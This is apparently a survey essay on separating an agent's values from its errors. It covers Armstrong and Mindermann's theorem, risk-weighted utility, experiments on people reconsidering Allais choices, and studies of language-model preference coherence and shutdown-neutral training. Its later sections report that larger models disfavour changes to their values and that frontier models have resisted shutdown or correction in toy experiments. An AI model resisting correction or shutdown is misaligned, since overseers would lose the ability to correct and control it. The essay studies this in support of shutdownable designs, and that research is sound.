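A planner and a reward function fit a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that fits the policy when paired with that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy in question.

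For example, suppose an agent can either comply with a shutdown request or resist it, and it always complies. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for complying | Reward for resisting | What the agent does | What a rational planner would do with the same rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Complies | Comply |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Complies | Resist |
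| Indifferent: complies whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Complies | Either |

On the rational reading, the agent values compliance and makes no mistakes. On the anti-rational reading, it always makes the worst available choice by its own rewards. On the indifferent reading, compliance is a fixed habit that serves no goal. A developer who upgraded the agent's planner without changing its rewards would get an obedient system if the rational reading were correct, and a resistant one if the anti-rational reading were correct.

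Offering the agents the upgrade may not distinguish them. The rational agent gains nothing from the upgrade, so it may well refuse. The anti-rational agent would decide with its present planner, and would refuse because refusing gives it the lower reward.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. If those situations include being offered a patch, the observer can predict whether a departure will last but still can't tell whether it is a value. A designer who has only seen the agent do ordinary work can't even predict whether the departure will last.

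In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong contrasts this with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which is true. But which reward function is true matters to anyone who wants to promote what the agent wants. A helper that always chose compliance on the agent's behalf would do perfectly under the rewards in the first row and as badly as possible under those in the second. If it tossed a coin, it would lose half of the most it could lose under either row. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that whatever policy the helper follows, under some reward function it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

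### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. A program for any pair that fits the data, including the correct one, needs only a few more instructions to run the planner, store the resulting policy, and output an indifferent planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. The indifferent pair is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

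The anti-rational pair is also easy to write, because it only adds a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward function. Reversing both signs again restores the original pair, so neither pair can be much more complex than the other.

These conclusions depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, so they restrict the result to languages that can express the extra steps briefly.

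Even a brief addition could matter more than they suggest. If we halve a pair's probability for every extra bit in its program, and the two minus signs take ten bits, the reversed pair starts out about 1,000 times less probable. That is a good reason to prefer the first row of the table to the second. But this penalty would not rule out the indifferent planner if the correct pair is far more complex than the simplest one.

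Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable account of a person's values and errors is not among the simplest that fit the person's behaviour, because it would have to include the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is less convincing for a designed AI system. The correct description of a satisficer with a short utility function and a one-line threshold might be among the simplest.

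For people at least, we need something other than simplicity to decide whether a departure is a value or an error. Armstrong and Mindermann call this "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't get these assumptions from observation, but people must already share many of them, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

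### Exchanging probability for utility

Even if an agent maximises expected utility perfectly, we may not be able to separate its beliefs from its values by observing its choices. Suppose an agent has to prepare for two states of the world. In the first, someone presses its off switch today, and in the second nobody does. The number of units of some good that each action produces depends on the state. The agent will give up as many as nine units in the second state to gain one in the first.

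The agent might think that the chance of a press is 90% and value a unit equally in both states. It then values an action at 0.9x + 0.1y. Or it might think that the chance is 10% and value a unit 81 times as highly when someone presses the switch. In that case, it values the action at

0.1 × 81x + 0.9y = 8.1x + 0.9y.

This is nine times the first total for every action, so the two agents always make the same choices. The numbers come from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022). *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that, with two states, any probability between 0 and 1 fits the same preferences if we rescale the utilities to match. Robert Nau points out in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that such scale factors affect choices exactly as beliefs do.

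If people actually press the switch on 10% of days, the first agent has a false belief, while the second has accurate beliefs and an unusual value. A designer who wanted an agent to be ready for rare shutdown requests could build either one.

Evidence about whether someone will press the switch today would not reveal which agent the designer had built. Suppose both agents receive a warning that is three times as likely if someone is going to press the switch as if no one is. The first agent's probability of a press rises from 90% to about 96%, and the second's from 10% to 25%. Both now value one unit if the switch is pressed as much as 27 units if it is not.

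The agents start to behave differently if they compare their forecasts with records of past days. The first agent finds that it overestimated the chance of a press and lowers its estimate to 10%. It then values a unit if there is a press at only a ninth of a unit if there isn't, so it stops preparing for shutdown. The second agent finds no error in its forecast and keeps preparing.

Economists often avoid the ambiguity by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. In the example, 90% would then be the only belief that fits. But choices among bets can't show whether the assumption is true. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* proves that data beyond ordinary choices can identify the agent's actual belief.

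### Risk weighting

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of choice that raises the question of value or error in a harder form. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities. This is a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight. If a gamble has two outcomes and p is the probability of the better one, its value is

worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome).

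The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, and r determines how much it counts the chance of doing better. When r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². It would then value a 50% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, at

0 + 0.25 × (100 − 0) = 25,

although the expected utility is 50. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies the same function to an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200. The value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the agent refuses a bet with an expected utility of 50.

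For gambles with more outcomes, the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and adds each improvement over the previous one, weighted by r applied to the probability of doing at least that well. An outcome's weight therefore depends on both its own probability and the probability of a strictly better outcome, as Easwaran explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026).

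Buchak regards r as a legitimate attitude to risk. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, stresses that the book offers an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. With r(p) = p², a 20% chance of a prize (otherwise nothing) is worth four times as much as a 10% chance, though the prize is equally good in both cases. Two people can therefore agree on how likely and how good every outcome is but disagree on whether to accept a bet. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) distinguishes an agent's probability for an event from the event's decision weight. The cautious agent believes it has a 50% chance of winning and gives that chance a weight of 25%.

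Other writers use the same arithmetic to describe a mistake. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (2017) considers a buyer who will receive something worth $1 or $2 with equal probability. The buyer counts the first dollar in full, since it is certain, but gives the second less weight than its probability of one half. If the weight is the probability squared, the total is $1.25 instead of $1.50. The formula is Buchak's, but the paper's premise, taken from prospect theory (a psychological account of choice under risk), is that such an agent "fundamentally misvalues random events".

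In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew represents the caution in the utilities by letting an agent value an outcome differently depending on the gamble that led to it. Winning 100 by luck might be worth only 50 to a cautious agent, because it could easily have won nothing. The agent then has accurate probabilities, maximises expected utility, and still values the gamble at 25.

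| Reading of the caution | Calculation | Value of the gamble after the agent corrects its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | 0.25 × 100 | 50 |
| Attitude to risk | r(0.5) × 100 | 25 |
| Lower value for a lucky win | 0.5 × 50 | 25 |

Behaviour can rule out some versions of these readings. Suppose a fair coin decides the gamble, and the cautious agent values a bet on heads at 25 and a bet on tails at 25. A fixed belief about the coin can't explain both values, because the probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 100%. But the agent might misjudge each bet separately, overestimating the chance of the bad outcome each time, and its behaviour would then look exactly like Buchak's attitude to risk.

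Pettigrew's reading faces a difficulty that the policy-following utility function also faces. If we may treat 100 as a different outcome whenever it results from a different gamble, we can find utilities to fit any preferences. Pettigrew avoids this by requiring the utilities to follow from a single risk function, so that only one utility function fits, apart from its zero point and unit. Buchak also objects that gambles are means and outcomes are ends, and that utilities belong only to ends. Pettigrew replies that people may reasonably care how an outcome comes about. Someone might think it worse to kill a prisoner personally than to let a firing squad do it, although the prisoner dies either way.

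Even if the caution is a legitimate attitude, the agent may not protect it. Suppose that the agent can choose between a certain 30 and the 50% chance of 100, and that someone offers a patch that would make it maximise expected utility. Its patched successor would take the gamble, which the present agent values at only 25, so it refuses the patch. If it expects to face the same choice twice, the certain options are worth 60 in total. The successor would take both gambles and have a 75% chance of at least 100 and a 25% chance of 200. The present agent values this at

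0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = 62.5,

so it accepts the patch. It would have no need of the patch if it could commit itself to taking both gambles.

### What an agent could learn from its own code

Edward Elliott argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that choices radically underdetermine an agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that can read its own code has evidence besides its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns policies, and two programs with the same policy can work differently inside. Someone might object that the problem matters only to outside observers, because the agent's internal structure usually determines whether a departure is a value or an error.

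*What is Risk Aversion?* (Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, 2016) includes an example from the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler refuses to exchange his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he dislikes risk. The gambler replies that he is used to risk but has little use for a second or third copy. Someone else might refuse the same bet because they hate gambling. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a theory meant to explain or guide choices has to distinguish these two people. The two would also choose differently in other bets. The gambler would accept if the prizes were things he wanted three times as much of.

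Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, proposes a test for whether two descriptions of an agent differ in substance or only in notation. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that preferences which fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we can replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10, and adjust the choice rule to match. Elliott compares this to measuring length on a different scale, because the new theory still has separate, independent parts for beliefs and utilities, each part matches its counterpart in the old theory, and any combination of the two leads to the same preferences as before, so an agent that found such numbers in its code would have no error to fix.

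By the same test, risk weighting and state-dependent utility describe agents with different working parts, not just ordinary expected utility in new notation. One program might store a probability of 0.5 and square it before choosing, while another stores 0.25 and uses it directly. An agent could tell which program it was by changing one part and watching what happened to the rest. It could also rule out being the indifferent planner if a change to its reward function changed its plans.

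This is a good answer to much of Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle, but only for a system that can separate its parts. The paperclip maker in Salib's argument has its goals spread across billions of parameters, so it could not easily run the test.

Examining an agent's parts separately can also mislead. Elliott describes an interpretation in which a stored belief and a risk function together function as a single probability. Suppose an agent stores 0.25 for an event that happens half the time, and its choice rule takes the square root of every stored number. The rule turns 0.25 into 0.5, so the agent behaves as an ordinary maximiser. The stored number looks like an error, but if the agent corrects it to 0.5 and leaves the rule alone, it will weight the event at about 0.71 and take reckless gambles. The agent has to know how the whole system uses the number before it can tell whether the number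 is wrong.

Finding r in the code doesn't settle whether r is a flaw either. Buchak and her critics could read the same program, agree that it stores accurate probabilities and then squares them, and still disagree about whether a rational agent would do that. Internal structure can show where a departure is and what would happen if the agent changed another part. Deciding whether the agent ought to count the departure as an error also requires a normative assumption.

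The designers could try to supply that assumption by stating their intentions, perhaps in a code comment explaining that they squared the probabilities on purpose to make the agent cautious. The agent would then know that r was deliberate, but it would have a reason to keep r only if it already cared what its designers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about people. Some researchers hope to reinterpret human biases as efficient ways of reaching our ancestors' goals, but this assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, and they don't. Even an agent that cares what its designers want needs to know why they wanted r. If they added it only because the agent's early forecasts were poor, the agent might remove it once its forecasts improved.

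The agent could instead ask whether it endorses r after thinking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this would identify a person's true values. People have blind spots about their own biases, and even the order of questions can change what they say they value. Some people who break the axioms also change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. An agent's verdict could depend on its history in the same way. The cautious agent above would keep r if offered the patch before one gamble and give it up if offered the patch before two. Since its verdict would decide what its successor was like, a different sequence of offers could produce a different successor.

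## Experiments in which people reconsider choices that break the axioms

People also depart from expected utility. Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have shown people their departures and asked whether they want to keep them, mostly using choices between lotteries. The results bear on Omohundro's expectation that an agent that examines itself will remove its irrationalities.

### The Allais choices

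The best-known departure comes from a problem the French economist Maurice Allais put to Savage at a Paris conference in 1952. In the version Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each gamble pays as follows.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
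| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because the half-million is certain. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

u($500,000) > 0.1u($2,500,000) + 0.89u($500,000) + 0.01u($0),

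which simplifies to

0.11u($500,000) > 0.1u($2,500,000) + 0.01u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires the opposite inequality. The pair of preferences violates independence, though Buchak's risk-weighted theory permits it.

Savage gave the usual answers himself, and so "famously contravened his own theory", as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden put it in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. He then reconsidered, reasoning that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble of a pair he chose, so only the other 11 tickets matter. On those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) begin *When Choices Are Mistakes* with his conclusion that he had "corrected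 an error". Savage granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense can't be wrong, but he thought that in a subtler sense they can be.

Savage could have satisfied independence by changing either answer, because the axiom only requires the two to match. Someone willing to take a 10-in-11 chance of the larger prize could keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Allais thought neither answer needed correcting, because it can be reasonable to care about certainty when it is available.

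### Gilboa's criterion

In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after someone explained its analysis to them. By this criterion, Savage's original answers were irrational for Savage, but the same answers could be rational for Allais. We can use the criterion to sort departures from expected utility, counting those that people abandon after an explanation as errors and those that they keep as values.

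The criterion does not assume that the axioms are correct. If an explanation persuaded someone to start breaking an axiom, their earlier obedience would be the error. An awkward consequence is that a person who keeps a choice because they didn't understand the explanation counts as rational. An AI system might likewise keep a departure from the axioms only until it became capable enough to understand the case against it.

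### Giving people an argument against their choice

MacCrimmon's *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968) reports an early experiment of this kind. He gave people decisions in which they were likely to violate the postulates of expected utility theory, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. People may give way to an expert in such a discussion without being convinced. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some people revise their choices out of embarrassment when an experimenter explains the violations to them.

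Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 subjects hypothetical Allais choices, then had each subject read an argument against the choices they had made. Those who had broken the axiom read a case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Few changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response. This makes it less likely that people simply do what an experimenter seems to want, but the evidence is weak because the study was small and no money was at stake.

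*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers repeated the design with real payments and confirmed the result. In one of these experiments, 87 of the 147 subjects obeyed the axiom at first and 60 broke it. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it, but 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it, 31 of them to the pattern that Allais defended. The number who obeyed the axiom went from 87 to 86.

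Many people in this experiment changed their minds, which changed the kind of violation but made the group no more coherent. Before the arguments, people broke the axiom about equally often in Allais's direction and in the reverse direction. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 remaining violations were in Allais's direction. Nobody has offered a good reason for the reverse pattern, and most of the people who began with it gave it up. By Gilboa's criterion, the reverse pattern was usually an error, but obeying the axiom was also an error for more than a third of the people who had initially obeyed it.

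### Letting people choose the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge their choices by principles that they had already accepted. They showed 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, simple pictures of six rules. Two were transitivity and independence. The others were:

- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose an option from a set of three, choose it again when one of the others is missing.
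- Dominance: choose a lottery if it gives you a better chance than the alternative of exceeding any given amount.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a possible result with the same probability, replacing it with another shared result should not change your choice. Allais's choices break this rule, because tickets 12 to 100 are the shared part.
- Consistency: make the same choice whenever you face the same two lotteries.

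For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it determine their choice between lotteries or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Finally, whenever a subject had accepted a rule and then broken it, the researchers showed the two decisions side by side on a screen. The subject could change the lottery choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave both unchanged. Any decision could determine their payment.

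| Rule | Subjects who accepted it | Violations by those subjects | Changed the lottery choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
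| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | 84% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Overall, people who resolved a conflict changed their choice to fit the rule almost four times as often as they dropped the rule. To check whether people would defer to any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as a rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should choose C over A. Only about 11% accepted these. When people broke an opposite rule that they had accepted, they changed their lottery choice 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

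The evidence that violations are errors is much weaker for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this axiom again online with 500 people, of whom 75% accepted it and 25% accepted its opposite. When people broke independence after accepting it, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases and dropped it in 24%. The figures for the opposite rule were 31% and 22%, so people were about as willing to correct their choices to fit that rule as to fit independence.

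The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices to fit independence as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). This is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that better reasoners are more likely to accept the axiom when it conflicts with their choices.

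Many of the conflicts that people left alone may reflect fatigue rather than errors or values. In a version of the experiment where subjects paid $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule, they left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last, probably in part because some of them had got tired.

### Replications and a different design

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They agree that people want to follow the axioms, but conclude that people see violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They find no evidence of this for the other four rules. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a more complicated rule even when someone points it out.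 If so, some of the violations people keep are errors they haven't understood, which is a difficult case for Gilboa's criterion.

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design because they thought it favoured the axioms. An ordinary axiom may look better next to an absurd opposite than it would alone. The design also covered revisions only by people who had accepted a rule, which left out anyone who rejected it from the start and broke it deliberately. Herweg and colleagues called the axioms "choice assistants", dropped the opposite rules, and let everyone revise all the choices related to an axiom together. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that could reveal a reason for breaking an axiom, as in this example.

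| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery A dominates, since both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30 and A has a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for B. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to choose B.

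The main results come from 237 subjects at the University of Bonn, each of whom dealt with four axioms. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the axiom, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. Of the 240 violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. The share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence, the axiom Savage corrected himself to obey.

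Part of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is about whom to count. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had rejected an axiom at the start, the share of violations they classed as intentional fell to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for consistency and 63% for branch independence. In about 70% of the cases they call intentional, the person had rejected the axiom from the start and never changed their mind. Some of these people may have had a considered objection, and others may have misunderstood the axiom or not bothered to revise. Even without them, Herweg and colleagues found many more deliberate violations of transitivity than Nielsen and Rehbeck did, so the change in design probably matters too.

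The way the lotteries appeared on the screen also affected how often people broke the axioms. About half of the 237 subjects violated dominance at least once. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries with each one's prizes listed in order of size, and none of them violated dominance. The plainer list may have prevented errors by making the better lottery obvious. But it also hid which prizes in one lottery were matched with which prizes in the other, and so removed the reason to expect regret. The violations could therefore have been either errors or attempts to avoid regret.

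Herweg and colleagues also review experiments in which people revisit their choices without hearing anything about axioms, and the choices tend to become more consistent with expected utility. Reflection seems to remove some departures, but which ones people keep depends on the axiom, how it is explained and how the choices are displayed.

### From people to designed agents

Revising a lottery choice does not change how a person makes decisions. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who preferred to choose for themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone can sincerely want their preferences to be transitive and still be unable to make them so. An AI system that can edit its own code could make that change permanently, and so might lose departures from the axioms that people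 reject but keep making.

We also can't tell from the revisions which part of a person caused the departure. Someone who overestimates the chance of drawing ticket 1 and someone who knows that chance but gives it too much weight might both switch to Gamble 3 after reading Savage's argument. Gilboa's criterion can classify both departures as errors without identifying where in the person either one arose. These experiments therefore can't test whether a departure's location determines whether an agent keeps it.

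Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects also had no reason to share Armstrong's worry about a permanent loss, because the lotteries paid at most $30 and changing an answer affected only that answer. A person who would correct a single lottery choice to satisfy an axiom might refuse to commit to following the axiom for the rest of their life.

A designed agent could also respond to arguments differently from a person. Its designers might train it to defer to explanations or to resist them, and it might recognise violations of independence as easily as people recognise violations of transitivity. The experiments give some support to Armstrong's use of people as counterexamples, because they indicate that an agent can reflect on an axiom and still decline to follow it. But the proportion of students who do so can't be used to estimate the proportion of AI systems that would.

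None of these experiments included completeness among its rules. The subjects had to pick a lottery each time, and Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment can't identify indifference or a preference for choosing at random. Someone with no preference between two lotteries would have looked the same as someone with a slight preference. The experiments are most relevant to departures like risk weighting, and provide no direct evidence about whether an agent would fill the preference gaps that Thornley's proposal relies on.

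## Evidence from trained models and from systems that rewrite themselves

The arguments and theorems about self-improvement describe an agent whose preferences, beliefs and choice rule are separate, and that picks its own successor. Current AI systems differ in both respects. A neural network stores what it has learned across billions of parameters, with no separate module for preferences. It also rarely decides how it will change. Developers choose its next round of training, or a program keeps whichever version scores best on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

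Such a system could therefore lose a designed departure from expected utility because later training rewarded something else, without ever judging the departure to be a mistake. The departure could also last only because nothing in later training worked against it. To interpret an experiment, we need to know what the training or benchmark selected for, and whether that included the departure.

### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

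In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function can represent the preferences that large language models state. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

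They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When one set of averages and variances predicts a model's choices well, the model is choosing roughly according to a single ranking.

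Larger models fitted this description better. They were more decisive, and their preferences formed cycles less often, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller in larger models, even when a model had to work out the probabilities, as with the result of an election. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

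This resembles what Omohundro predicted, but it does not support his explanation that agents remove their own irrationalities. Mazeika and colleagues compared different models trained by developers, none of which had revised itself. Developers mainly train language models to predict text and then to give answers people rate highly. The models may have become more coherent because they learned more from the text, without anything in them favouring coherence for its own sake.

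Larger models also showed one departure more clearly. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of up to five years, and the larger models' choices fitted hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. A hyperbolic discounter might divide the value of a payment by one plus the number of months until it arrives. It would value $100 in 12 months at $7.69 and $110 in 13 months at $7.86, so it would prefer to wait for the $110. A year later, it would value the $100, now available immediately, at $100 and the $110 at only $55, so it would take the $100. An agent that foresaw this reversal would have a reason to stop its later self from switching, but greater capability evidently did not remove the pattern from these models.

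Some readers objected that language models often pick an option because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues replied that some models express indifference this way, since a model that always answers "A" chooses each option equally often when the options are shown in both orders. This is reasonable, but an even split could also come from a gap in the model's preferences. To distinguish indifference from a gap, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split stayed even.

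In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues tested how models regard changes to their values. When a model preferred one outcome to another, the researchers described a future in which it had come to prefer the second, and measured the utility it assigned to that future. Larger models tended to assign lower utility to futures that reversed stronger preferences. Goal-content integrity would predict this, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. Cullen and colleagues note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) that frontier models have resisted shutdown or correction in several experiments with toy settings.

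### Retests with newer models

Whether a language model's preferences look coherent depends heavily on the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used for fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. These models probably have few gaps in their preferences on those topics, because no utility function can predict a choice that a model makes at random. But the paper also found a mismatch between the utilities and the models' behaviour, so a ranking that predicts what a model says it prefers may have little influence on what it does.

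*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on six conditions from economic theory. The models nearly always had a definite preference, and they scored from 0.957 to a perfect 1 on transitivity. They failed the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment usually corrected their violations of a similar rule.

Moral questions produced less orderly choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of choices each, varying the severity of the cases and the order of presentation. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking of moral principles, and only eight fitted one decisively, with probabilities of at least 90% for the preferred option. GPT-5.2's answers fitted a single ranking most often, in ten of its 12 sets.

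A utility function may also fit a model's choices in a test without describing how it would choose elsewhere. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that the true test of coherence is whether a model's values extend to new cases. It also questions whether coherence simply increases with size. Some smaller models trained on a larger model's output may be more coherent than that larger model.

Models' numerical judgements can also be inconsistent. If a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that a single utility function could not faithfully summarise such estimates. Their result is about preferences that models attribute to people, so a model might have orderly preferences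 of its own and still fail this test.

These studies suggest that ordinary training tends to produce decisive and mostly transitive preferences, though other departures from coherence persist. A designer who wants a model to have incomplete preferences will probably have to train for them deliberately.

### Training agents to lack a preference about shutdown

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer lifespans. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and each run ended after a fixed number of moves unless the agent pressed a button that extended it. An agent without a preference between lifespans should choose at random between a short run and a long one, then collect as much as it can in a run of that length.

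A reward for coins alone would teach the agent to choose whichever length offered more of them. Thornley and colleagues therefore made each length less rewarding the more often the agent had already chosen it. They grouped runs into a series, and in run i the agent's reward for a coin was

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. N is the number of earlier runs of that length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant set to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the reward for another long run is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, and the reward for a short run by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23.

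The agent can't tell how far through the series it is, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses every available length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

They measured the first property by "neutrality", which in a grid with two possible run lengths is 0 for an agent that always picks the same length and 1 for an agent that picks each equally often. They measured the second by "usefulness", the expected fraction of available coins the agent collects in a run of its chosen length. In their main example, a run lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Ten agents with a conventional reward averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Ten agents with the new reward averaged 0.99 and 0.90.

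The usefulness score does not count the value lost when an agent collects a less valuable coin. In this example, the conventional agents pressed the button almost every time and collected a coin worth 3. The others pressed it in about half their runs and collected a coin worth 2 in the rest, for an average of about 2.5. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticises this kind of loss. If a developer later trained these agents on the total value of their coins, the reward would favour pressing the button every time.

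Thornley and colleagues also tested the case where a trainer doesn't know how much an agent could earn in a run of each length. They stopped dividing by m and varied one coin's value while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. This is a fairly lenient standard, since an agent that chose one length 89% of the time would score about 0.5. Thornley and colleagues argue that even an agent with a biased split would have no good reason to give anything up to bias it further, because it could have chosen one length directly.

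Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models. They trained networks on many grids and tested them on new ones, where the networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality. These networks were also 11% or 18% more useful than networks trained with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that random choice may have kept the networks from relying too heavily on details of the training grids.

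The language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were given prompts with four options: a good and a bad short trajectory, and a good and a bad long one. After training on 2,048 prompts, both models split their choices almost evenly between the good short option and the good long one, even on kinds of task that had not appeared in training.

A second test had the same structure as Thornley's paperclip example. The models could choose to make a longer trajectory more likely, which raised the expected score but lowered the score at each trajectory length. The researchers had never trained the models on prompts that involved chance in this way.

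| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the most likely choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

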